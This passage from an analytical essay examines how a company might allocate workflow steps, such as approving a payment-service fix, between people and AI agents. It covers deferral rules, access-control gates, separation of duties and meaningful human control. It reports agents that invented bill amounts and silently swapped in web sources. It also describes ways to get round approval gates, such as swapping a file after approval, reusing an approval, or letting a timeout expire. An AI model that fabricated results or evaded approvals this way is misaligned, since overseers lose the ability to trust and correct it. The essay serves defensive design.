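Two companies with 33 errors each could have quite different problems. With the limit of 100 cases, 23 of the errors are in cases that no person saw, and the company can see the cause in its staffing and reduce the errors by hiring. With the mistaken sorting, 16 of the errors are in cases that no person saw, and hiring doesn't help because those cases look like the other 700 easy ones and never reach anyone. To find them, somebody has to check cases that the model was confident about, and a random check of one in ten would find only about three of the 30 missorted cases.

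Like any rule that gives work to the better performer, this one keeps people involved only while they are better. If the company installs a model that errs on 4 percent of the middling cases and 9 percent of the hard ones, the person is worse on every kind of case, and the rule stops passing cases to them. That may be fine for sorting routine payments, but not for approving a release. A company can delay the change by giving more weight to errors in decisions no person made, but somebody has to choose that weight at design time, and the choice determines how many decisions people get.

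### Mammograms with one reader or two

A Swedish trial of breast screening tested a much more cautious rule on real patients. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In the trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), an AI system gave each examination in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The score therefore determined whether a second radiologist read an examination, but at least one radiologist read every examination.

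Veronica Hernström and colleagues published the results on cancer detection in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. The trial had assigned 105,934 women at random to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers, and the analysis left out 19 of them:

| | AI-supported screening | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
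| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with a similar rate of false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, since screening also detects some that would never have caused harm. A more telling measure is the number of cancers that appear after a clear result and before the next screening. Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that this happened to 82 women in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The ratio was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.65 to 1.18). The trial did not establish that AI-supported screening misses fewer cancers, but it met its own standard for showing that screening with fewer readings was not appreciably worse.

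This is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole but weaker evidence for the allocation rule. The radiologists also saw the risk score, and the system marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring images. These prompts may have helped them find some of the extra cancers, which they would then have found without any change in who read what. A low score could also make a radiologist reading alone less careful, which would work against the rule. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it can't separate these effects.

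The lower limit is the part a company could copy most easily. A rule for step 3 might send fixes that X1 scores as low-risk to one engineer and those it scores as high-risk to two. If X1 scored a dangerous fix too low, one person would still read the code, whereas learning to defer would leave the fix entirely to X1.

### Dividing steps by how programmable they are

Learning to defer needs many similar cases with known answers, which a company that repairs its payment service twice a year will never have. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) suggest a rule that needs no such record because it depends on the kind of step. They gave 16 office tasks, in areas such as data analysis, writing and design, to 48 freelance workers and four AI agent set-ups, then converted recordings of their screen activity into comparable sequences of steps.

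The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even for drawing a logo. When both succeeded at a task, the agents needed 88.3 percent less time than the people. The two agents whose costs Wang and colleagues could estimate charged $0.94 and $2.39 per task on average, against $24.79 for a person. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that people and agents should divide a task by *programmability*, at three levels:

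| Level | Example | Suggested performer |
|---|---|---|
| Readily programmable | Cleaning a spreadsheet | An agent |
| Half programmable | Designing a logo | Unclear; agents need better tools or better skills with a screen and mouse |
| Less programmable | Reading figures from photographed bills | A person |

One data analysis task illustrates the division. An agent had failed the task because it couldn't find its way through the folders. When a worker collected the files, the agent did the analysis correctly, and together they finished 68.7 percent faster than a worker doing everything. It would take many more examples to show that the levels predict who should do what. The levels also change as models improve. The agents in the study ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which much stronger models have since replaced, so an allocator that relies on programmability needs a new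 assessment whenever the company changes models.

Other findings from the study should worry any allocator that judges performers by their past work. One agent could not read a set of photographed bills, so it made up plausible amounts and delivered them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another had trouble with the company reports that the user had supplied and quietly looked for reports on the web. An allocator that counted finished tasks would record both as successes and send these agents more work of the same kind. (People also varied in how much they gained from AI tools. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those without it, and those who handed over whole tasks worked 17.7 percent slower. By the study's own percentages, though, only about three of the 48 workers had handed over a whole task.)

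In the payment repair, programmability is a good guide for step 5, where a script installs the approved version, but it is misleading for step 4, the approval. The company can easily program an approval, for instance by releasing any fix that passes the tests and has no listed defects. Programmability therefore favors giving step 4 to an agent, although a wrong approval would do as much damage as before.

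### An AI system assigns the steps

An AI allocator can combine all this information and more. It can read the description of the fault, compare what each performer costs, detect that Ben hasn't answered for an hour, and change the assignment. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), all of Google DeepMind, describe in *Intelligent AI Delegation* how such a system might work when tasks pass along chains of AI agents and people. They define *delegation* as handing over authority and responsibility along with the work, so their proposed allocator also decides who receives that authority and responsibility.

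The allocator first splits the task. It should delegate a piece only if somebody can check the result precisely, and split the piece further if nobody can. It reserves some pieces for people. AI agents and people bid for the rest, and the allocator compares their price, speed, record and certificates before agreeing a contract with one of them. The contract covers monitoring, access to data and penalties. Performers who pass on part of their work may pass on only the permissions that part requires, and they may need outside approval to pass on any.

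The allocator keeps monitoring the performer after choosing it, and can give the work to another if the performer falls behind, overspends, stops responding or fails a check. How the allocator should respond depends mainly on whether the damage is reversible. For example, it may automatically reassign a failed log search, but if a performer fails while sending refunds, the allocator should stop or call a person.

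Some of this would improve the payment repair. Tomašev and colleagues want an allocator to consider how critical a step is and whether anyone can undo it, two factors that programmability leaves out. They also suggest that the allocator should sometimes give people work that an AI system could do more efficiently, so that people keep the skills they need to judge the results. Learning to defer would never do that, because its calculation treats each case separately and doesn't count what Ben learns from a review.

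The difficulty is how the allocator decides which pieces need a person. Tomašev and colleagues mention three reasons for using a person: no AI agent is reliable enough, none is available, or the field requires human oversight. The first two disappear as AI systems get better and more numerous, so in the long run only a requirement from outside the allocator's own calculation would keep Ben at step 4. X1 could split the approval into checkable questions, such as whether the tests pass and whether the refund total matches the bank's figure, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable would still be a matter of judgment. Tomašev and colleagues think that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what counts as success, but in their scheme the allocator classifies the task.

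Bids and records can also mislead an allocator. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can build an excellent record by accepting only simple jobs. They also warn that dependence on a few underlying models makes failures happen together. X1 might pick X2 as reviewer because X2 has the best record, and the record might be good partly because X1 and X2 overlook the same defects. Their paper proposes a design but doesn't test it, so it can't show how often an allocator would make such mistakes.

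Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, tested an AI allocator, though only in simulation. Their *manager agent* receives a goal from a person, breaks it into tasks, assigns these to people and AI workers, follows their progress and revises the plan. They want the person to be "on the loop", setting goals and supervising while the manager agent makes the moment-to-moment decisions. The manager agent can see the tasks and the messages about them, but it may not see its client's current priorities or the contents of documents that workers produce.

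They built 20 simulated workflows, such as preparing a company for the stock market or recalling a product, with simulated human workers. They then compared three managers, all running on GPT-5, and scored them from 0 to 1:

| Manager | How it chooses | Goal achievement | Adherence to constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Takes a random action each time | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step by step | Reasons about the current state before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
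| Assign-all | Gives every task to a performer at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that decided everything at the start achieved the most, but the one that kept making decisions during the work followed the constraints better. The second result matters more for safety because the constraints include deadlines, prohibited actions and, in some workflows, evidence that someone has signed off. Even the better constraint score, 0.589, is mediocre. Results varied widely between workflows, and language models graded much of the work, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

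Waiting for people explains part of the trade-off. The step-by-step manager took 46.9 simulated hours on average, largely because tasks assigned to human workers delayed the tasks that depended on them. Assigning everything at once saved time in 16 of the 20 workflows. Rewarding an allocator for speed therefore creates a constant incentive to bypass people, especially at the steps where they are most careful.

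Masters and colleagues ran the step-by-step manager with GPT-5 and then with the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5 scored higher on goal achievement, but the two models adhered to constraints about equally well. GPT-5 planned much more actively, splitting 217 tasks compared with GPT-4.1's 15, but it sent fewer than half as many messages and checked on progress far less often. Both models are now well behind the best available, and a newer one might adhere to constraints better. But this comparison gives no reason to assume that an allocator that is better at finishing projects will also be better at respecting limits.

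In the manager agent's list of permitted actions, the action for assigning a single task has a note telling the manager to "avoid for approvals/sign-offs or human-only items". To get an approval, the manager can send a message asking for one or create an explicit step for a person. The advice is right, but the manager could ignore it, so a company that relied on it would need some way to enforce it. The list also contains an action that assigns all unassigned tasks to one performer at once. Its note recommends it for demonstrations and "low-stakes phases" and doesn't mention approvals. A manager agent that judged the payment repair to be low-stakes could use this action to give X2 the release approval along with every other unassigned task.

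## Reserving steps for people

Masters and colleagues tested a manager agent that could assign approvals like any other task, with only a line of advice discouraging it from doing so. A company that wants people at steps 4 and 6 of the payment repair needs a firmer rule, but it doesn't have to go back to naming a performer for every step. It can reserve those two steps for Ada and Ben, leave the other four open to all four performers, and forbid the same performer from doing both steps in certain pairs. The allocator can then choose any assignment that follows these rules.

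### Authorisation and routing

Russell and colleagues define *authorisation* as the range of performers who may carry out a task, and distinguish it from routing, which sends the task to someone. In their example, only the finance director, the senior loans manager and the financial accountant may finalise a loan, however the work reaches them. For step 4 of the repair, the authorised performers would be Ada and Ben. A company can add an AI system to a role, so a rule meant to reserve a step for people should name them or require that the performer be a person.

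Authorisation needs its own check because routing can change during the work. A worker can delegate items, such as when a chief accountant going on leave passes all outstanding work to an assistant. The software can also escalate an item, such as from an accountant who missed the deadline to the chief financial officer. If the company checks who may approve a release only when the item is first assigned, delegation and escalation both bypass the check. Ben, with thirty items on his list on a Friday afternoon, could delegate the approval to X2 along with everything else without noticing.

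Of the five products that Russell and colleagues examined, only COSA separated authorisation from routing. Staffware and WebSphere MQ Workflow let workers execute any item that reached them, so X2 could approve the release once Ben had passed it on. In COSA, the approval would appear on X2's list, but X2 could only pass it to someone else. COSA also let people whom the routing rules never selected do the work if they were authorised and a colleague handed it to them. That would suit a head of engineering who may approve releases but normally shouldn't have to.

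*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes the tools an agent can call from what it may do with them. X2 might need the company's release tool to look up which version is live. If the same tool can also approve releases, X2 can call that function, and only an authorisation check prevents the call from taking effect.

### An instruction or a permission

If the company only instructed X1 and X2 never to approve a release, it would be using what *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. The paper accepts such prompts as guidance for a model but advises against relying on them where a hard mechanism could enforce the rule.

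*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 14 policy layers in products already in use and finds that 5 depend on the model obeying its own prompt. It also finds that developers can write rules that software applies mechanically, while rules that ordinary users write in plain language generally end up as instructions to the model. A head of payments who types "only people approve releases" into an assistant's settings is therefore probably relying on the model to obey, with no software enforcing the rule.

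*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested how well such requests work. Three language models from different families were told to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and then judged 150 cases five times each. Together they permitted 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations. One model treated the request "please execute this" as approval and permitted all of them, while the other two demanded confirmation even for some legitimate deletions. The models also often judged the same case differently from one run to the next, so a step reserved in this way might stay with people one day and go to X2 the next, even if nothing had changed.

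A *permission*, by contrast, takes effect outside the model. In *AgentCap* (2026), every tool call passes through a gate between the agent and its tools. The agent chooses the action, and fixed rules determine whether it goes ahead. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), such a gate records what kind of action the agent is attempting, with what arguments and at what point in the work, and then checks whether any rule forbids it. If none does, the gate passes the call to the tool. Otherwise, the agent gets a refusal and the tool never receives the call. In the repair, the gate would refuse X2's call because X2 is not on the list for step 4, regardless of whether X2 had misread its instructions, obeyed a manager agent or been misled by text in a bug report.

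*Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS, a system of this type, raised compliance with policies from 48 to 93 percent. In Jing's own system, attacks succeeded 7.7 percent of the time, compared with 98.3 percent without protection, though the system also refused 11.1 percent of harmless tasks. The exact difference between instruction and gate is uncertain because Jing works alone and was testing his or her own design, and the instructed models faced fewer cases. A good part of the improvement came from a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach on the computer. Without it, 30.8 percent of attacks succeeded. In the repair, for example, X2 could bypass the gate if it found a password for the live service.

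The tests also showed that in an early version of the gate, an approval covered only a description of what was to run, so the agent could get the approval, swap the file and run something else. Another version accepted the same approval twice. Jing now ties each approval to the exact contents of the file and lets the agent use it only once. Ada's approval at step 4 needs the same limits. Otherwise X1 could change the refund formula after she read it, and the records would still accurately show that a person approved the release.

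### Separation of duties

Authorisation applies to each step separately, so it allows Ada to write the fix and then approve it. *Separation of duties* prevents this by requiring different performers for the two steps. Russell and colleagues give the example of a cheque, which one person prepares and another countersigns. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that AI agents may rely on, applies the rule to publishing by preventing anyone from publishing a version they wrote, even if they have the right to approve other people's. The check is in the programming interface that changes a document's status, because an agent could call that interface directly even if the "publish" button were hidden from the author.

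The rule is traditionally meant to prevent fraud, because two people would have to collude to commit it. Wang and Li (2007) point out in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* that this protection is weaker if the two are close relatives. Their main example is a university workflow for grant proposals, in which reviewers must not be the applicant or have a conflict of interest with the applicant.

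X1 and X2 are a more extreme case than any pair of relatives, because their shared blind spots can defeat the rule even without collusion. Jing also cites a warning in an industry analysis about agents routing approvals through one another, which would make the separation a formality. When a rule is meant to provide an independent check of the work, the company should therefore count X1 and X2 as one party.

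### Counting the permitted assignments

The effect of these rules on the repair is small enough to count by hand. Each row of the table adds a rule to those above it, except the last row, which removes a performer.

| Situation | Permitted assignments |
|---|---|
| Any performer at any step | 4,096 |
| Only people perform steps 4 and 6 | 1,024 |
| The reviewer differs from the writer | 768 |
| The approver differs from the writer | 576 |
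| X1 and X2 count as one party for the reviewer rule | 448 |
| Ben is absent | 18 |

Six steps with four choices each allow 4⁶ = 4,096 assignments. Reserving steps 4 and 6 leaves two choices at each, which reduces the number to 4⁴ × 2² = 1,024. The reviewer rule removes a quarter of these, because only three of the four performers may review the fix, whoever writes it.

The effect of the approver rule depends on who writes the fix. If X1 or X2 writes it, there are three possible reviewers and two possible approvers, so steps 2, 3 and 4 can be filled in 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 ways. If Ada or Ben writes it, the other person must approve it, which gives 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 ways. The remaining steps can be filled in 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 ways, so the total is (12 + 6) × 32 = 576. If X1 and X2 count as one party, only a person can review code written by either of them. The 12 ways become 8, and the total becomes (8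 + 6) × 32 = 448.

This last rule removes the 128 assignments in which one instance of the model reviews the other's code. Those assignments satisfy a rule requiring "different performers", but the only person who looks at the fix before release may be an approver relying on the review. With all four rules in force, the allocator can still choose from 448 assignments and has complete freedom at steps 1 and 5, which is much more flexibility than it would have if the rules named a performer for each step.

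When Ben is away, only Ada may approve the release and decide on a rollback. She can't also write the fix, so X1 or X2 must write it, and then only Ada may review it. There are two possible writers and three possible performers for each of steps 1 and 5, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 assignments. In all of them, Ada reviews the fix, approves the release and decides on a rollback.

Every rule is satisfied, but nobody else will catch a defect that Ada overlooks, and she may be tired by step 6. If the company treated X1 and X2 as separate parties, 36 assignments would remain, and an AI system would do the review in half of them. Having an AI system do the review would give Ada less work but make the review weaker.

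The company could instead limit the load directly. Cohen, Crampton and colleagues (2013), in *Iterative Plan Construction for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, include rules that restrict how many tasks from a given set one performer may take. If nobody may perform more than two of steps 3, 4 and 6, the company has 352 permitted assignments while both engineers are there and none when Ben is away. (Such a limit counts steps, so it would treat an hour of careful review the same as a two-minute decision.)

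### Whether a permitted assignment exists

Dos Santos and Ranise (2017) warn in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* that security rules can make a case impossible to finish without breaking them. The *workflow satisfiability problem* is to determine whether, given the steps, the performers, the authorisations and the constraints between steps, every step can be assigned an authorised performer without violating any constraint.

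For the repair, a computer can quickly try all 4,096 assignments. In general the problem is much harder. Wang and Li proved that it is NP-complete, meaning that a computer can check a proposed assignment quickly but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Rules requiring different performers are enough to make it this hard, because they turn it into a famously difficult colouring problem. Each step is a point, each performer is a colour, and a line joins any two steps that need different performers. Assigning the work then means colouring the points so that no line joins two of the same colour.

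But hard colouring problems typically have many points and few colours, whereas a company usually has few steps and many performers. Wang and Li's algorithm exploits this difference. Let *k* be the number of steps. If a step has at least *k* authorised performers, somebody will always be left for it after the other *k* − 1 steps are filled, so the algorithm can set that step aside. Each remaining step has fewer than *k* candidates, which leaves at most *kᵏ* combinations to try. The running time is on the order of *kᵏ⁺¹n*, where *n* is the size of the whole input. Adding ten steps can therefore increase the running time far more than hiring a hundred engineers.

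Cohen and colleagues found a faster method for constraints that depend only on which steps share a performer, not on who that performer is. Their algorithm treats assignments with the same pattern of sharing as equivalent and keeps one example of each. With a hundred performers, six steps can be assigned in a trillion ways but have only 203 patterns of sharing, the same number as with ten performers. Apart from less important factors, the running time grows as 2 to the power *k* log *k*, where *k* is the number of steps. They also showed that no algorithm can be substantially faster unless a widely used conjecture in complexity theory is false.

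The rule about X1 and X2 needs more than this because it depends on which performers are involved. Wang and Li showed that if a company may define any relation between performers, the problem probably becomes intractable, even when measured by the number of steps. But the relation "runs on the same model as" is easier to handle because it sorts performers into groups that don't overlap. Cohen and colleagues' method also handles rules based on such groups, and *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2016) lists them among the rules that keep the problem tractable.

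A relation like "tends to overlook the same defects as" would describe the danger better, but it doesn't sort performers into groups. X2 might share some blind spots with X1 and others with a third system, even if X1 and the third system share none. A company with six steps can still check a rule based on this relation by trying every combination, but one with sixty may have to use the cruder rule based on groups.

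### Absences during the work

An assignment that exists in the morning may be impossible by the afternoon. Wang and Li call a workflow *resilient* if the remaining performers can complete it despite a given number of absences, and they distinguish three levels:

| Level | Who may be missing | Example of a suitable case |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Some performers are absent before the work starts, and nobody leaves later | Work that takes fifteen minutes |
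| Decremental | Performers may leave at any point and don't come back during the case | Work that takes a day |
| Dynamic | Performers may leave and return, with a limit on how many are absent at once | Work that takes several days |

They describe the decremental and dynamic levels as a game. Before each step, an opponent removes some performers, and the allocator must assign a step to someone who is left. The workflow is resilient if the allocator can finish it however the opponent plays.

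Under the rules that permit 448 assignments, the team can complete the repair despite any one absence known at the start, but an absence that begins midway may block it. For example, the rules allow Ada to write the fix while Ben is in the office. If Ben then goes home ill before step 4, the team can finish only by discarding Ada's work and starting again from step 2, because Ada may not approve her own fix and the AI systems may not approve anything. This risk exists in all 192 assignments in which a person writes the fix.

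The allocator can avoid the risk by always giving step 2 to X1 or X2. Whichever engineer is present can then review, approve and decide on the rollback. This strategy makes the repair resilient to one absence at a time, even at the dynamic level. Reserving the decisions for people therefore gives a small team a reason to have AI systems write the fixes. The company may not want this, since Ada would understand a fix better if she had written it.

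An allocator therefore has to look ahead to the remaining steps as well as check that the next performer is authorised. Looking ahead is computationally harder than finding a single assignment. Wang and Li showed that checking decremental or dynamic resilience is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. Philip Fong's *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018) settled the difficulty of static resilience, which is probably between the two. Crampton and colleagues had by then found an algorithm for dynamic resilience that is practical if both the steps and the possible absences are few. Fong objects that there may be many absences, since even 5 percent of a large workforce is a lot of people, but this hardly matters for a team with two engineers.

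### When nobody authorised is available

However well the allocator plans, the day may come when the approval is due and neither Ada nor Ben can be reached. The company then has four possible responses:

| Response | What happens at step 4 | Does the reservation hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The fix stays unreleased until Ada or Ben returns | Yes |
| Escalate | Another person decides | Yes, if that person is authorised |
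| Stop safely | The company suspends payments until a person can decide | Yes |
| Let the AI proceed | X1 or X2 approves the release | No |

Waiting is the simplest option, but the payment service keeps charging customers twice in the meantime. Waiting at step 6 can be worse, because if the new version sends refunds to the wrong accounts, it will keep doing so until somebody returns.

Escalation avoids the delay if the company has chosen the substitutes in advance and checks their authorisation like anyone else's. If the escalation list ends with "any available performer", the step is no longer reserved for people on the nights when the team is most stretched. The substitute also has to be able to judge the fix, and a finance director may be authorised to approve a release without understanding the code. A third engineer with the same rights as Ada and Ben would be a better solution, because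 the company would still have 448 permitted assignments whenever one of the three was away.

When designing the system, the company must decide what state is safe to stop in. Neither version of the payment service is safe, because the old one charges customers twice and the new one may misdirect refunds. Suspending payments loses sales but adds no wrong charges, and a fixed rule can suspend them after, say, fifteen minutes without an answer. The rule leaves the choice between the versions open until Ada gets back.

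When nobody is attending, Jing's sandbox also refuses anything nobody has authorised. When someone is attending, the agent may ask for wider access, and Jing warns that people can be persuaded. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore brings the person in only after a fixed rule has refused an action. The person can then choose to allow the action once, narrow what the agent may do, or confirm the refusal. For a reserved step, the company should remove the option to allow the action once. Ada can perform the approval herself, but she shouldn't be able to let X2 perform it.

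It may still be right to let the AI proceed without a person's answer when there is no safe way to stop and delay would do more harm than a wrong decision. For example, a company can't pause an aircraft in flight as it could a payment service. The step is then reserved for a person only if someone answers, and the workflow should describe it that way.

The exception also lets the allocator bypass the reservation. If X1 sends the approval to Ben during his holiday and lets the time limit run out, X2 can approve the release without anyone breaking a rule. X1 could learn to do this without intending to, simply because it is rewarded for speed. A company that wants the exception should therefore use a fixed rule to determine when nobody is available, and the rule should require that every authorised person be asked first.

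## When human control is meaningful, and whether deferred allocation keeps it

A permission check can ensure that only Ada or Ben approves a release, but not that the approver has the time or information to decide. Critics of autonomous weapons noticed the same weakness in official promises of human control, and the phrase *meaningful human control* comes from their argument with the British government.

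### From weapons to a general theory

In March 2013, a junior defence minister assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be legal if the aircraft assessed the target properly. Article 36, a British group that works to prevent harm from weapons, used this conflict in its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) to argue that the government had to define human control. Somebody always sets some limits for a weapon's mission beforehand, so even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in a weak sense.

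Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. It said the operator and planners need information about the target area, why an object was identified as a target, the mission's purpose and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

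The phrase then spread without the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' research institute for disarmament, noted that people who used the shorter version could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over each attack. A company's promise of "human control of payments" is ambiguous in the same way. If Ada revises the rules for releases once a month and X2 applies them, a person controls the release process but not this week's release.

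*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds a philosophical theory of such control on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold, roughly, that people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons. Their theory is *compatibilist*, meaning that people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes fully explain it. On this view, a person can also remain responsible for something a machine does, provided the person and the machine stand in the right relation. If responsibility instead depended on a special human power to escape causes, handing a decision to a machine might end it.

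Meaningful human control requires more than a person's presence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. Nothing happens without that push, yet the operator has neither the information nor the options to influence the outcome. Another operator might have plenty of influence but misunderstand what the system can do.

### Tracking and tracing

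Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. *Tracing* means that people can follow an outcome back to at least one human being in the chain of design and use. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) specify in *Meaningful human control* that this person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system.

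They explain tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the room's temperature but stays put when only the humidity changes. We can test whether a system tracks a reason in the same way, by changing the reason, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes.

Suppose that Ada adds a check to the installation script at step 5 of the payment repair, so that the script installs a version only if every test refund goes to the account that paid. Her reason is that customers should get their own money back. The script tracks that reason because it blocks a version that sends even one refund elsewhere, but still installs a version that differs only in the colour of a button. Now suppose that X1 controls releases and that its developers rewarded it for closing cases quickly. X1 releases a risky fix as fast as a safe one, and releases both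 faster when a deadline approaches. Tracking fails because X1's behaviour changes with the deadline but not with the risk to customers' money.

A system can also fail by missing a fact. In 2016, a car in automated mode crashed, killing its driver, because the software misclassified a large white truck as sky. The driver had good reason to want the car to brake, but the car did not respond to the truck that made braking urgent.

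Tracing succeeds if Ada approves a fix that X1 wrote, has read the code, knows X1 tends to miss unwritten refund rules, and knows she will have to answer for the release. It fails if the approver is an engineer who joined last week and has only a vague idea of what X1 is. The log contains the approver's name in both cases. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the similar example of someone who supervises an automated car without understanding traffic rules.

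A system can meet either condition without the other. If someone copied the installation script from another company, it might block every version it should, even though nobody at this company understands why. If an engineer knowingly installs a script that deploys every version, the harm traces back to someone who understood the script.

### Whose reasons count

Tracking is defined in terms of "reasons", but it is not obvious which reasons count, or whose. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers can use it to prevent *responsibility gaps*, situations in which no moral agent is responsible. One important distinction is between the reasons that move a person and the reasons that should.

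The head of payments may want the fix released on Friday because the board meets that afternoon, but the risk to customers is a good reason to wait until Monday. If X1 releases the fix on Friday, it tracks what moves her, and if it waits, it tracks what ought to move her. Under the first reading, a system can be under meaningful human control while it does something plainly wrong. Under the second, it can be under control while it defies everyone in the company, and it would be odd to call that human control even if the result were good.

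This matters less for responsibility when the trace leads to one person. If the head of payments ordered the Friday release and understood the risk, she answers for it under either reading. The question is harder when several people's reasons conflict. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe software that scores recorded job interviews. The employer wants more applicants and less discrimination, the applicants may want a say in how they present themselves, and the software may be unable to satisfy both. They ask how to define the relevant human in such a case and acknowledge critics who consider the whole concept ill-defined.

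The critics are right that if Ada wants to wait and the head of payments wants to release, tracking alone doesn't determine whose wishes X1 should have followed. But a company can settle this for one step by writing down whose reasons prevail there. At step 4, for example, the approver's view of the risk could override any deadline. The philosophical dispute would remain open, but the company could check whether X1 had followed the right person.

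### Four properties to check

Tracking and tracing are hard to apply when building a system, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four more concrete properties. The middle column of the table applies them to two scenarios from their paper, the interview software and an automated car that a driver must supervise.

| Property | A failure in driving or hiring | A failure in the payment repair |
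|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations and stays inside it | The employer lets software score facial expressions without having settled whether that is acceptable | X1 freezes customers' accounts to stop the double charges, because nobody ruled it out |
| People and AI systems have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | The driver and the car each treat the other as being in control | Ada believes X1 is watching the live service, but X1 closed the case after deployment |
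| People have the ability and the authority to act on their responsibility | A manager signs off hiring recommendations without assessing anybody | Ada may refuse a release but has five minutes to read it |
| Explicit links connect what the AI system does with people who know they are responsible | Nobody can find out who set the passing score | Ben sets a refund limit that he takes for a test setting, and it goes live |

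The first property extends an idea from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads and conditions in which an automated car can operate. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also specify what the system ought to do, as distinct from what it can do. For example, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but its proper use is driving nails.

For the third property they adopt a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues, which amounts to a pair of inequalities:

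*responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability*

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. If a company cuts Ada's time, it reduces her ability to find defects. Unless it also reduces her responsibility, it is blaming her for defects she had no chance of finding, even if she has final authority. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make the same point about a driver who has final authority over a fully autonomous car but has lost track of the traffic or lost the skill to drive.

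They admit that the fourth property requires more than tracing originally did. The link must let an investigator trace a wrong refund back to the decisions that led to it, and the person making such a decision must know at the time that it is theirs. In the table, the log would lead an investigator back to Ben, but he didn't know he was deciding anything about live refunds.

These properties came from structured brainstorming among engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, so they are a sensible checklist but have no record yet of preventing harm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also expect the boundaries of the moral domain to remain unclear, because people disagree about morals.

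None of the four properties determines whether a person or an AI system performs a step, which is encouraging for a company that wants to leave the choice open.

### The argument for deferred allocation

Such a company could argue as follows:

1. A step that the workflow leaves open can be given to a person.
2. When it matters, someone with authority will give it to a person.
3. That person can then decide in substance.

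Therefore people keep control of the steps on which safety depends.

The first premise is true when the company writes the workflow, but it secures only the option of having a person perform the step. If X2 approves every release for a year, the company never uses that option. The option can also lose its value while unused. After a year, Ada and Ben may still be listed as possible approvers, but they will have read none of the code that the service then runs on. Anyone relying on the first premise should therefore ask when a person last performed the step.

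The second premise depends on the allocator noticing in time that a case matters. But an allocator can't tell whether a release is dangerous without doing much of the approver's work. A one-line change to how amounts are rounded looks trivial but may alter every refund the company pays.

Suppose the company releases 200 fixes a year, four of which could cause serious harm, and a careful approval takes half an hour. Having people approve everything would take 100 hours a year. A good allocator might send them only 30 fixes, including three of the four dangerous ones, and leave X2 to decide on the fourth by itself. The approvals would then take people 15 hours, which saves the company $8,500 at $100 an hour. Suppose also that a bad release costs $500,000. If X2 is five percentage points more likely than Ada to let the dangerous fix through, the added expected loss is $25,000, and deferring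 is a mistake. If the difference is only one point, the added loss is $5,000, and deferring saves money. The company probably doesn't know which figure is right, since it sees so few dangerous fixes. The calculation also leaves out that when X2 approves a fix, no person who understood it decided to release it.

The allocator may also recognize the danger too late. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) warn against giving people moral tasks without the time or information to perform them, as when an autonomous car suddenly hands a difficult traffic situation to its driver. The person then becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design. At step 6 of the repair, X1 might watch the live service and pass the decision to Ada only when the figures look alarming. If the new version misdirects 300 refunds a minute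 and X1 waits ten minutes, 3,000 have gone out before she hears of it. She needs 20 minutes to understand the problem, and another 6,000 would go out in that time. She can roll back at once without understanding the problem, but a fixed rule could have done that sooner.

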